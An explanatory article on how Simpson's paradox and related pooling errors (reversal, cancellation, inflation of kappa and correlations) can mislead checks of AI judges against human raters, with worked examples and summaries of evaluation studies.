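# Simpson's Paradox and Other Pooling Errors in Checking AI Judges Against Human Raters

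## How AI judges are checked, and how pooling can reverse the result

An AI judge is a language model that evaluates another model's output in place of a human rater. Developers use judges to test new models, compare rival ones and filter training data, because human raters are slow and expensive, while a language model can grade thousands of answers in an afternoon. To check whether a judge's grades can be trusted, researchers usually have the judge and human raters grade the same items, then measure how well they agree. The items tend to come from many domains, such as programming, essays and medical questions, and researchers often pool them, computing one statistic on all the items together. Statisticians have known for over a century that pooling can mislead. In the most famous case, Simpson's paradox, a comparison that goes one way in every part of the data reverses when the parts are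 combined.

### What a judge does, and how people check it

The judge receives a prompt, one or two answers to it, and usually a written rubric. It returns a score (such as 1 to 5, or 0 to 1), a label (such as whether the answer breaks a rule), or a pairwise choice of the better answer. Research on combining several judges into a panel, such as *CARE* (2026), covers all three kinds of output.

Agreement among judges is weak evidence that any of them is right. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, point out that judges can agree because they share a bias towards long, well-formatted or fluent answers. Validation therefore needs a human reference, which is the rating or preference that people gave to the same item, often the median or majority of several raters. *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether language models respect the norms of research integrity, validated its judges fairly carefully.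 Although its two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of 20,548 responses, the researchers still sampled 1,000 responses, 200 from each of the five prompt framings. Three people labelled every sampled response, and the researchers compared each judge with the majority label. Many studies do much less. Of the 49 studies of health-care judges in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026), 13 involved no human experts in the validation, and another 21 had between one and four.

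Researchers use several statistics to compare an AI judge with human raters. Accuracy, or raw agreement, is the share of items on which the judge's label matches the human one. Correlation measures how closely the judge's scores rise and fall with the human scores, on a scale from −1 to 1. Cohen's kappa corrects raw agreement for the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance but is calculated from disagreement, and it works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing.

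*Judge's Verdict* (2025) gives the formula for kappa as (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe), where Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. The correction can be large. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a second review of that field, found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. One study in the review had raw agreement of 0.80 but a kappa of 0.59. The review attributes this to one rating category dominating the data, but the two figures imply chance agreement of about 0.51, which is roughly what two evenly used labels would give. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations on which people voted for the better answer, *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports that human raters matched one another 82.7% of the time, but with an alpha of 0.478. For ordered scales, researchers often prefer a weighted kappa, which penalises a gap of several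 points more heavily than a gap of one.

People disagree with one another, so by convention a judge is called reliable when it agrees with people about as well as they agree among themselves. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) follows this convention, using ten pairs drawn from five annotators. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI systems, also met this standard. Six annotators labelled 30 responses each, and the judge matched them in 86.7% of 180 comparisons (kappa 0.71), while pairs of annotators matched each other in 88.9% of 90 comparisons (kappa 0.76).

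None of these statistics gives the direction of a judge's errors. A judge that scores every item 0.2 above the human rating still correlates perfectly with the human ratings. Finding the direction requires the mean error, which is the judge's score minus the human score, averaged over items. A judge is biased if its mean error is systematically above or below zero, either overall or for one kind of output.

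All of the figures above can also be computed on a slice, a subset of items that share a property such as domain, language or length, and they often differ between slices. In *SciIntBench*, agreement was lowest on covertly framed prompts, both between pairs of people and between people and judges. When Gemini 2.5 Flash graded news summaries in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), its correlation with human raters was 0.75 for factual consistency and 0.49 for relevance. A pooled figure that falls between the slice figures is at least a rough guide to them, but in Simpson's paradox the pooled figure can fall outside their range.

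### Simpson's paradox

Karl Pearson described effects of this sort in 1899, as did Udny Yule in 1903. Edward Simpson's short article followed in 1951, and Blyth named the paradox after him in 1972. In Blyth's strict version, an outcome can be less probable with B than without it overall, even though it is at least as probable with B as without it both when a third condition C holds and when C fails.

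Simpson's own example, in *The Interpretation of Interaction in Contingency Tables* (1951), was a pack of cards that a baby had played with, leaving some dirty. An investigator wants to know whether court cards (kings, queens and knaves) are more common in one colour. Among the dirty cards, 4 of the 12 red ones and 3 of the 8 black ones are court cards. Among the clean cards, the counts are 2 of 14 red and 3 of 18 black. In both piles, court cards are less common among the reds, yet in the full pack each colour has 6 in 26. Simpson then relabelled the same numbers as a medical trial. Treated men survived more often than untreated men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7), and treated women more often than untreated women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5), but in the combined population half of the treated and half of the untreated survived. Simpson thought the pooled answer sensible for the cards and the separate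 answers sensible for the patients, so the choice depends on the causal question and cannot be made from the numbers alone.

In Simpson's example the association only vanishes. The best-known case in which it appears to turn round is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, in the autumn of 1973. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, a gap far too large to be chance. Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell then looked at the departments one by one. Charpentier (2025), in *When Numbers Mislead Us*, reprints the counts for six of them, which were the largest:

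| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women were admitted at a higher rate than men in four of the six departments and at a slightly lower rate in the other two, yet their overall rate was about 14 percentage points lower. This happened because just over half of the men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most applicants. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, recalculate the overall rates for both sexes, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. The rates become 39% for men and 43% for women. Bickel and colleagues adjusted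 for department across the university and also found a small but statistically significant bias in favour of women.

Berkeley is not strictly a Simpson's reversal, because departments C and E admitted men at a higher rate. A comparison of two kidney stone treatments fits the definition exactly. *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors* (Dai and Wang, 2025) reproduces the figures. The first treatment succeeded in 93% of patients with small stones, against 87% for the second, and in 73% of patients with large stones, against 69%. Yet its overall success rate was lower, 78% against 83%, because three quarters of its patients had large stones, compared with fewer than a quarter of the second treatment's patients.

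### Three pooling errors

Writers use the name "Simpson's paradox" loosely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) applies it to any association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is split into parts. When checking a judge, it helps to distinguish three errors, because they have different causes and remedies.

A reversal, which is Simpson's paradox in Blyth's sense, occurs when a comparison goes one way in every slice and the other way when the slices are pooled. The kidney stone data show a reversal, and the Berkeley admissions data nearly do. Simpson's trial is a borderline case because its pooled comparison shows no difference.

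In a cancellation, opposite errors in different slices average out to a pooled error near zero. For example, an AI judge that is too generous in one domain and too severe in another can appear unbiased when its errors are pooled. This is not a reversal, because the slices did not agree on a direction. Simpson mentions cancellation in passing, crediting a textbook by Maurice Kendall, and then builds what he calls "a more curious case".

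Inflation occurs when pooled agreement is higher than the agreement within the slices, because the slices differ in their average ratings. Yule's example from 1903 has this form. Suppose that half of all fathers and sons have some trait, that a tenth of mothers and daughters have it, and that neither line inherits it. If the father–son and mother–daughter records are mixed in equal numbers, 43% of the offspring of parents with the trait have it themselves, against 30% of offspring in general. The apparent inheritance comes entirely from the difference between the sexes. In the same way, an AI judge can seem to track human opinion because both the judge and the human raters score coding answers higher than essays, even if their scores are unrelated within each task.

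The encyclopedia uses the term "amalgamation paradox" for any case in which the pooled association is stronger or weaker than the association in every part. Inflation is the upward form, and reversal is the special case in which the sign also changes. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) instead calls amalgamation a special case of reversal. The encyclopedia's classification fits the definitions better, because an association of 0.2 in one slice, 0.3 in another and 0.6 in the pool is an amalgamation paradox but not a reversal.

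Some work on language models also uses the term "Simpson's paradox" loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) examines whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute makes it more biased about others. It finds no such spillover when all contexts are pooled, but when they are separated, it finds significant harm for physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability status in the ambiguous contexts. The paper calls this Simpson's paradox, but it is at most a cancellation, and perhaps only dilution, where a real effect in some contexts is averaged with many contexts that have none. The practical warning is just as serious, although pooling hid the harm and did not reverse its sign.

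### A worked example

In this invented example, the same data show both a reversal and a cancellation. An AI judge and a panel of people score 200 answers from 0 to 1, 100 in coding and 100 in writing. Long answers are common in coding and rare in writing. Each cell below gives the number of answers and the judge's mean error (the judge's score minus the human score).

| | Long answers | Short answers | All lengths |
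|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 answers, +0.15 | 20 answers, +0.20 | 100 answers, +0.16 |
| Writing | 20 answers, −0.15 | 80 answers, −0.10 | 100 answers, −0.11 |
| Pooled | 100 answers, +0.09 | 100 answers, −0.04 | 200 answers, +0.025 |

In both the coding and writing rows, the judge is 0.05 harsher on long answers than on short ones, relative to the human raters. In coding, it over-scores answers of both lengths, but long ones by 0.05 less. In writing, it under-scores both, and long ones by 0.05 more.

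Pooling the two domains reverses the result. The 80 long coding answers contribute 80 × 0.15 = 12 points of error and the 20 long writing answers contribute 20 × −0.15 = −3, which makes 9 points over 100 answers, or an average of +0.09. The short answers contribute 20 × 0.20 = 4 points from coding and 80 × −0.10 = −8 from writing, which makes −4 points, or an average of −0.04. The judge now appears 0.13 kinder to long answers, which looks like the bias towards verbosity that Shin and Sala describe. Docking 0.13 from every long answer would remove the pooled gap, but in each domain the judge would go from 0.05 harsher on long answers than on short ones to 0.18 harsher.

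The 0.13 has two parts. One is the real difference between long and short answers in the same domain, −0.05. The other comes from the mix of domains. Coding makes up 80% of the long answers and 20% of the short ones, a difference of 0.6, and the judge's error is 0.30 higher in coding than in writing for answers of the same length. Multiplying 0.6 by 0.30 gives 0.18, and 0.18 − 0.05 = 0.13. The judge appears to prefer long answers mostly because it is more lenient towards code, which makes up most of them.

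A less lopsided mix can also reverse the result. With a difference of 0.30 between the domains, the pooled gap changes sign once coding's share of the long answers exceeds its share of the short ones by more than 0.05 / 0.30, or one sixth. If coding made up 60% of the long answers and 40% of the short ones, the judge would look 0.01 more lenient toward long answers.

In the bottom right-hand cell, the errors from the two domains mostly cancel. The judge's mean error is +0.16 in coding and −0.11 in writing, which average to +0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, an error most people would consider negligible. But if a company used this judge to choose between a model strong in code and one strong in prose, the judge's mean error would differ by 0.27 between the two domains.

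### When a pooled figure can reverse, and when it cannot

When the judge and the humans rate the same items, the pooled mean error is a weighted average of the slice errors. It equals the sum of w × e over all slices, where w is the share of items in a slice and e is the mean error there. Because the weights are never negative and add up to 1, the pooled error must lie between the smallest and largest slice errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the same fact for success rates. It also holds for accuracy, which is the average of a 1 for each match and a 0 for each miss.

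So a judge that is harsher than people in every domain is also harsher in the pool, whatever the mix. Errors of opposite sign can cancel, as +0.16 and −0.11 do, but the overall figure always stays between those two values because the judge and the humans share a single set of weights. The Berkeley data had two sets, one for men and one for women. The example also has two, one for long answers and one for short (0.8 and 0.2 in one column, 0.2 and 0.8 in the other). Each pooled column still lies within its own range, but the difference between the pooled columns can fall outside the range of the row-by-row differences.

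Averages can therefore reverse only if the two groups of outputs have different mixes of slices. According to the encyclopedia's matching theorem for two slices, no reversal can occur if belonging to a slice is unrelated to belonging to a group. The two groups' ranges of error across slices must also overlap. If the judge's error on long answers in both domains had been below its error on short answers in either, no mix could have made long answers look favoured.

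Suppose two models answer the same prompts and a judge scores every answer. Both models then have the same mix of domains, so if one has the higher average score in every domain, it also has the higher average overall. If users bring their own prompts and one model attracts more of the programmers, the mixes differ and the pooled result can reverse. The pooled result can also contradict the results within each length group, even with shared prompts, because length is a property of the answer and one model may write longer answers.

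Pooling can also reverse a result when the statistic is not a simple average of its values in the slices, and sharing the same items does not prevent this. Correlation is one such statistic. Suppose the human scores and the judge's scores both average 0.7 in coding and 0.3 in writing, and within each domain both have a standard deviation of 0.1 and are uncorrelated with each other. With equal numbers of items in each domain, the pooled correlation is 0.80, which *Judge's Verdict* classes as "very strong", so pooling has inflated the correlation. If the judge tended to order answers backwards within each domain, with a correlation of −0.5, the pooled correlation would still be 0.70, which is a reversal. Pooling can distort kappa in a similar way because it changes the chance agreement that kappa subtracts. Even an equal mix does not always prevent distortion. The encyclopedia cites an epidemiological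 example in which the odds ratio, a common measure of a treatment's effect, is the same in every subgroup but halves when the data are pooled.

It is hard to say how often pooling reverses a result. In simulations by Marios Pavlides and Michael Perlman, which the encyclopedia cites, the probability of a reversal in randomly generated tables was 3% or less, but validation data are not random. If answers are longer in one domain than in another, and the judge is more lenient in the domain with longer answers, the data already meet both conditions a reversal needs. Analysts can also divide the data in many ways, which gives them more chances to find a reversal and to count the same one twice. Yang and colleagues found that between 20% and 48% of the reversals in their real data sets were redundant, describing the same underlying pattern under another label.

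Splitting the data by one factor doesn't guarantee a stable answer either. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of additional factors, some set of probabilities makes the conclusion flip each time another factor is added. Their proof shows only that such data can exist, and a case with three or four flips must be very rare in practice. Still, a judge that is harsher on long answers in both coding and writing could be more lenient on them in every combination of domain and language.

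## The case for a single pooled figure

A pooled figure estimates a judge's average performance over a particular mix of items, and that average is what many decisions require. Suppose 60% of a company's requests concern programming and 40% concern writing, and the company wants to know how often a judge will agree with its customers next month. The natural estimate is the agreement rate on a sample with that mix. Measuring the two domains separately and weighting each rate by its domain's share of requests would give the same number.

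Choosing a model often calls for a single pooled figure, because a company tends to deploy one model for everything. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) point out in *JuStRank* that researchers mostly test judges on individual answers but use them to decide which of several models is better overall. They had 48 judges score the answers of 63 models to 500 prompts, then compared each judge's ranking of the models with a ranking based on human votes. The best judge reached a Kendall's tau of 0.83. Tau is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so this judge agreed with the human ranking on more than nine in ten pairs of models.

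### MT-Bench and the 80% figure

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) did much to encourage the habit of trusting one number. Six models answered MT-Bench's 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which of two answers was better. OpenAI's GPT-4 also judged the answers. It saw each pair in both orders, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer twice. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, while two human voters agreed 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%.

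GPT-4 had met the usual standard of agreement among people. Replacing a human voter with GPT-4 did not seem to reduce accuracy, and it saved a great deal of money. Automatic leaderboards with GPT-4 as the judge soon followed. Their rankings correlated at about 0.95 with those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives this correlation as the reason developers adopted the leaderboards so widely. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which evaluates an AI dental hygiene coach, still cites the "over 80%" result as background but adds that agreement varies with the task and the raters' expertise.

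The 85% comes from 859 votes. If the votes were independent, its 95% margin of error would be about 2.4 points and the margin on the human figure about 3.5, so chance could have produced GPT-4's four-point lead. A single category has roughly an eighth of those votes, which would give it a margin of nearly 7 points. The 85% also depends on which models Zheng and colleagues chose. Agreement rose from 70% for pairs of models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for pairs with very different ones. The six models ranged from LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, to GPT-4 itself.

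### Why averaging helps

A judge can be poor on single answers and still rank models well. Suppose the true quality of models varies with a standard deviation of 0.1. The judge and a human rater each score an answer at the model's true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3. Across single answers, the correlation between judge and human is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.09), or 0.10, which makes the judge look almost useless. Averaging 100 answers per model cancels most of the random error, cutting its variance from 0.09 to 0.0009, and the correlation between the averages is 0.01 / 0.0109, or 0.92.

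Machine translation researchers knew this pattern long before AI judges existed. Their standard automatic metric, BLEU, scores a translation by the short word sequences it shares with a human reference translation. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) draws on results that Ma, Bojar and Graham published from a 2018 contest between metrics. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 when each data point was a whole system, but below 0.5 when each was a sentence. Wei considers the system-level figure the relevant one in practice, since researchers use BLEU to choose between systems and settings.

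A system-level correlation has its own sample-size problem, because each system supplies only one data point. Shimorina (2018), in *Human vs Automatic Metrics*, compared three metrics with three kinds of human rating for nine systems that turn data into text. All nine correlations between metrics and ratings were significant across sentences, ranging from 0.49 to 0.73, but only one was significant across systems. With nine data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

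Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, offers a recent case with AI judges. The study mainly asks whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, but it also compares judges with people. Each of 25 models answered 20 prompts five times. Three AI judges scored the 2,500 answers on five traits, none of them scoring models from its own developer, and 151 people scored 300 of the answers. On single answers, the correlation between judges and people ran from 0.14 for deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusal). Averages for each model agreed better:

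| Trait | Judge–human correlation over 25 models, same 300 answers | Same, with judges' averages from all 2,500 answers | Reliability of the human averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Responsiveness | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Boldness | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.31 |
| Deference | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.31 |

The correlations on the 300 answers are somewhat inflated, because Contreras picked those answers to cover the full range of judge scores, and a wider range tends to raise a correlation. Judges and human raters still agreed poorly about deference after averaging, and neither of the model-level correlations for deference is distinguishable from zero. Noise in the human ratings can't be the whole explanation, since the human averages for verbosity were just as unreliable and the judges still reached a correlation of 0.53 with them. The three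 judges also agreed poorly with one another about deference. Contreras suggests that what counts as deferring depends on conversational norms. If people and judges mean different things by the word, averaging over more answers won't make them agree.

### Where the errors fall

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) gives another reason to care more about the overall ranking than about single verdicts. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a strength and sets the probability that item i beats item j at 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d is i's strength minus j's. The stronger item should win 55% of the time if d is 0.2 and 95% of the time if d is 3, so a verdict for the weaker item is little evidence of a bad judge when the pair is close. Judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs, and these mistakes do little damage to the ranking because reversing a verdict changes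 the log-likelihood (how well the model fits the verdicts) by exactly the size of d.

In one experiment, AI judges compared 200 school texts in pairs. Teachers had already ranked the texts by how easy they were to understand. Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, gave the same verdict in both presentation orders for only 22% of pairs, yet its final ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers'. GPT-5.4-nano was consistent on 78% of pairs, but its correlation was only slightly higher, at 0.69.

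This argument supports a pooled ranking but counts against a pooled agreement rate like MT-Bench's 85%. Brocai and Becker simulated judges that all agreed with people on exactly 60% of pairs but got different pairs wrong. The judges' rankings were worse when more of their errors fell on pairs far apart in quality. Gera and colleagues and Gao and colleagues also found that accuracy on single answers doesn't reliably predict how well a judge ranks models. Anyone who wants one number for choosing between models should therefore report how well the judge's ranking matches the human one.

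According to *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025), an error-prone judge can still rank models correctly if scores have only two levels and the judge behaves the same way towards every model. If a judge passes 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, a model with 60% good answers gets a pass rate of 60%, and one with 50% gets 55%. The gap is halved, but the order is right, and it will be right for any two models as long as the judge passes good answers more often than bad ones.

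With three or more levels, the guarantee fails. Suppose a judge scores answers worth 1 and 3 correctly but gives answers worth 2 an average of 1.2. A model whose answers are all worth 2 then averages 1.2, while a model with 40% of its answers worth 3 and 60% worth 1 averages 1.8. The judge ranks the second model higher, although the first model's true average is 2 and the second's is 1.8.

### Small slices and false alarms

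A pooled figure is more precise than figures for separate slices, because each slice contains fewer items. If a judge's true agreement with people is 80%, the 95% margin of error on n independent items is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). For 1,000 items, that is about 2.5 points. Dividing them into 20 slices of 50 raises the margin to about 11 points in each slice. Reducing it to 2.5 points in every slice would take 1,000 human-labeled items per slice, or 20,000 in all.

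Even if the judge were equally good in all 20 slices, chance alone would typically put the best slice at around 90% and the worst at around 70%. A reader who saw those figures in a table would probably conclude that the judge was good at one domain and bad at the other, and might write an explanation for the difference.

Significance tests don't solve the problem, because at this sample size they produce false alarms and miss real faults. If an analyst tests 20 slices where the judge has no defect at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each slice is tested at 0.25%. Agreement on a slice of 50 must then fall about 17 points below 80% before the analyst can call it worse. If the judge's true agreement on a slice was 70%, which is a serious defect, the uncorrected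 test would flag it a little over 40% of the time and the corrected test only about 14% of the time. Statistical methods that combine information across slices can help.

Some splits also add little. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the tau between the judge's ranking and the voters' was 0.94 on English comparisons, 0.89 on those in other languages and 0.89 overall. Reporting only the pooled figure for this judge would not have misled readers about differences between English and other languages.

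### What averaging cannot remove

A pooled figure applies only to the mix of items it was computed from, so the sample has to resemble what the judge will score in use. Averaging removes only errors that vary randomly from item to item. If a judge over-scores every answer of some kind by 0.1, its average over a million such answers is still 0.1 too high. This doesn't affect the ranking when all the models being compared benefit equally, but it distorts the ranking when one of them produces more answers of that kind.

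In Han and Kim's results, all five judges agreed poorly with the voters on individual verdicts (kappa between 0.05 and 0.30), partly because each comparison had only one human vote. But as defenders of averaging would expect, Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put only 2 of the 36 pairs of models in the wrong order once their verdicts were averaged. Twenty-five verdicts from either judge were enough to identify the voters' favourite reliably in 22 of the 23 pairs where voters had a clear preference, whereas eight of those pairs needed 50 or more human votes.

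GPT-6 Luna put 15 of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. In 16 of the 23 clear pairs, it failed to settle on the voters' favourite at any sample size Han and Kim tried, up to 100 verdicts. It scored Anthropic's models about 0.25 higher than the voters did, on a scale from 0 to 1, and more verdicts would only have measured that preference more precisely. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may explain the errors. But Claude Opus 5.5, a much larger model, also ranked the older Claude Opus 4 fourth of nine, while the voters ranked it seventh.

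Gera and colleagues found similar distortions across many judges. Most of their judges favoured the model Athene-70B, often enough to rank it first, while an early version of GPT-4 that ranked 27th with humans had a median rank of 38th among the judges. Such errors matter most when models are close in quality, because a small bias is then enough to swap them. Gao and colleagues found that judges' agreement with human rankings drops sharply among models of similar performance, which are usually what a developer is comparing when it tests two versions of its own model.

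Averaging several judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. On comparisons where Han and Kim's three cheapest judges each picked a winner, all three contradicted the human vote 15.8% of the time, against the 3.5% expected if they erred independently. Some of those human votes were probably careless, so the excess isn't all shared bias. Still, a majority vote of all five judges gave a tau of 0.78, below the 0.89 that Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached alone. Contreras reports another possible shared bias: the judges' verbosity scores correlated at 0.87 with word count, and people's at only 0.44. But the human averages were noisy, and correcting for their reliability of 0.31 would raise 0.44 to about 0.79, leaving a much smaller gap.

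## The case for reporting each domain separately

Suppose an AI judge and a human rater mark answers as pass or fail in two domains. In domain A each of them passes 90% of the answers, and in domain B each passes 10%. Within each domain, their verdicts are unrelated. With 100 answers per domain, the expected counts are:

| | Both pass | Only judge passes | Only human passes | Both fail | Agreement | Kappa |
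|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 0 |
| Domain B | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 82% | 0 |
| Pooled | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 82% | 0.64 |

The raters agree on 82% of answers in every row. In domain A, two raters who each passed 90% of answers at random would agree 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so kappa is 0. The same is true in domain B. In the pool, each rater passes half of the answers, so chance agreement falls to 50% and kappa rises to (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64, which a widely used scale calls "substantial". Yet the judge's verdicts only indicate which domain an answer probably came from and carry no information about which answers within a domain are better.

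The pooled kappa of 0.64 is entirely inflation, because kappa is zero in both domains. This limits one argument for reporting a single figure. Averaging the domain results, weighted by each domain's share of the items, gives the pooled accuracy but not the pooled kappa.

The size of the inflation depends on how far apart the domains' pass rates are. If two domains are equally large, the judge and the human both have pass rate p in one and q in the other, and their verdicts are unrelated within each domain, then the pooled kappa is (p − q)² / [4m(1 − m)], where m is the average of p and q. Pass rates of 80% and 60% give a kappa of only 0.05, so modest differences between domains inflate it only slightly. The inflation also depends on the mix of items. If domain A supplied 90% of the items in the example above, the pooled kappa would be 0.39, even though the judge had not changed.

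With slightly different counts, pooling can reverse the sign of kappa as well as inflate it. Suppose that in domain A both raters pass 80 answers, each passes 10 that the other fails, and they never fail the same answer. Domain B has the same counts with passes and fails swapped. The judge agrees with the human slightly less often than expected by chance in each domain, with a kappa of −0.11, but the pooled kappa is 0.60.

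Separate kappas can also mislead, because kappa tends to be low when nearly all items deserve the same label. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes (88%), 52 times on "yes" and once on "no", but had a kappa of only 0.18. Rebalancing the agreed cases to 27 and 26, while keeping the seven disagreements, raised kappa to 0.77. A kappa of 0.18 in a domain where almost every answer passes may therefore mean only that the sample had too few failures to test the judge. The four counts for each domain let readers tell whether the judge did poorly or the sample had too few failures, and they take up little more room than the kappa.

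### One coefficient for six benchmarks

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct test of a pooled agreement figure. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on three scales (0–5, 0–10 and 0–100). The students used the three scales in separate sessions, about a week or more apart, to make them less likely to remember their earlier scores.

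The study measures agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items rather than from differences between raters or noise. Unlike an ordinary correlation, the ICC falls if one rater consistently scores higher than another. For the human–model figures, the two "raters" are the students' average score and the models' average score. The table gives the results on the 0–5 scale, the average gap between the two scores as a fraction of the scale, and the reliability of each panel's average.

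| Benchmark | Human–model ICC | Average gap | Human panel reliability | Model panel reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B (similarity of two sentences) | 0.905 | 0.102 | 0.978 | 0.969 |
| MoralChoice (moral decisions) | 0.891 | 0.095 | 0.949 | 0.957 |
| ToxiGen (toxic language) | 0.862 | 0.130 | 0.953 | 0.963 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 0.582 | 0.100 | 0.930 | 0.573 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.565 | 0.157 | 0.881 | 0.820 |
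| MT-Bench (open-ended questions) | 0.517 | 0.085 | 0.899 | 0.632 |
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.111 | 0.957 | 0.944 |

The pooled ICC of 0.853 describes none of the six benchmarks well. Three benchmarks have ICCs slightly above it, three have ICCs far below it, and the simple average is 0.72. Benchmarks with widely varying scores contribute most of the variance, so they dominate the pooled coefficient. Li and colleagues give this explanation for the models' reliability and call the result a "reliability illusion". Differences in average score between benchmarks would also raise the coefficient, as in the opening example. The pooled figure is at most partly inflated, since it exceeds the average of the six benchmarks but not every one of them.

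The models' agreement with one another shows the problem most clearly. When the domains are pooled, the model panel looks about as reliable as the human one (0.944 against 0.957). On news summaries, the models reach only 0.573, against 0.930 for the students. Part of that gap comes from panel size, because an average over twelve students is steadier than an average over six models. After the standard correction for panel size, six students would be expected to reach about 0.87, still much higher than the models' 0.573.

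The models' average gap from the students was smallest on MT-Bench, at 8.5% of the scale, and larger on STS-B, where the ICC was highest. The two measures differ because the ICC depends on how large the errors are relative to the spread of the items' true scores. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the true scores have one of 0.3, the ICC is about 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01), or 0.90. With the same errors and a spread of only 0.1, it is 0.50. So on MT-Bench the models' scores were close to the students' in absolute terms but did not distinguish well between answers, which is what a developer comparing two good chatbots needs. Pooling does not distort the average gap, since the pooled value of 0.111 is the average of the six domain values.

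Each benchmark has only 25 items, so the individual figures are rough. By the usual approximation, the 95% interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.75 for MT-Bench and from about 0.8 to 0.95 for STS-B. The difference between those two is probably real, but the order of the bottom three could easily be due to chance. The same caution applies to the study's main recommendation, a 0–5 scale. That scale had the highest pooled ICC (0.853, against 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10) and did best on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench and the 0–100 scale on STS-B, but 25 items are too few to tell whether such small differences are real.

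### Three ways to average a rubric

Many judges now grade each answer against a list of criteria, marking each as met or unmet. Every criterion is then a slice, even if all the answers come from a single domain. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, distinguish three ways of turning such verdicts into one figure:

- Micro-averaging puts every verdict on every criterion into one long list and computes the statistic once.
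- Macro-averaging computes the statistic for each criterion, then takes the plain average.
- Item-level aggregation first combines each answer's criteria into a single verdict, such as pass or fail, then measures agreement on those verdicts.

Their example is a rubric with one criterion that is easy for the judge and one that is hard. The micro-averaged kappa is close to the kappa of whichever criterion supplies most of the pooled verdicts, while the macro-averaged kappa is midway between the two criteria's kappas. The item-level kappa depends on the rubric's weights and pass mark, so it may be close to either criterion's kappa or to neither.

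The figures can differ widely, as the opening example shows if A and B are two criteria applied to the same 100 answers, one that most answers meet and one that few do. The macro-averaged kappa is 0, but the micro-averaged kappa is 0.64. Micro-averaging inflates agreement because the judge and the human both mark the easy criterion as met more often than the hard one. If an answer must meet both criteria to pass, and all the verdicts are independent, the judge and the human each pass 9% of answers, but their choices are unrelated, so the item-level kappa is also 0.

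Macro-averaging avoids that inflation but can still misrepresent agreement on the final verdicts. Suppose half of all answers meet each of two unrelated criteria, and the judge matches the human perfectly on the first but guesses at random on the second. Both the micro- and the macro-averaged kappa are 0.50. Kappa on the final verdict is 1 if only the first criterion decides whether an answer passes, 0 if only the second does, and 0.33 if an answer must meet both. A company that acts on the final verdict needs the item-level figure, while an engineer trying to improve the judge needs the figure for each criterion.

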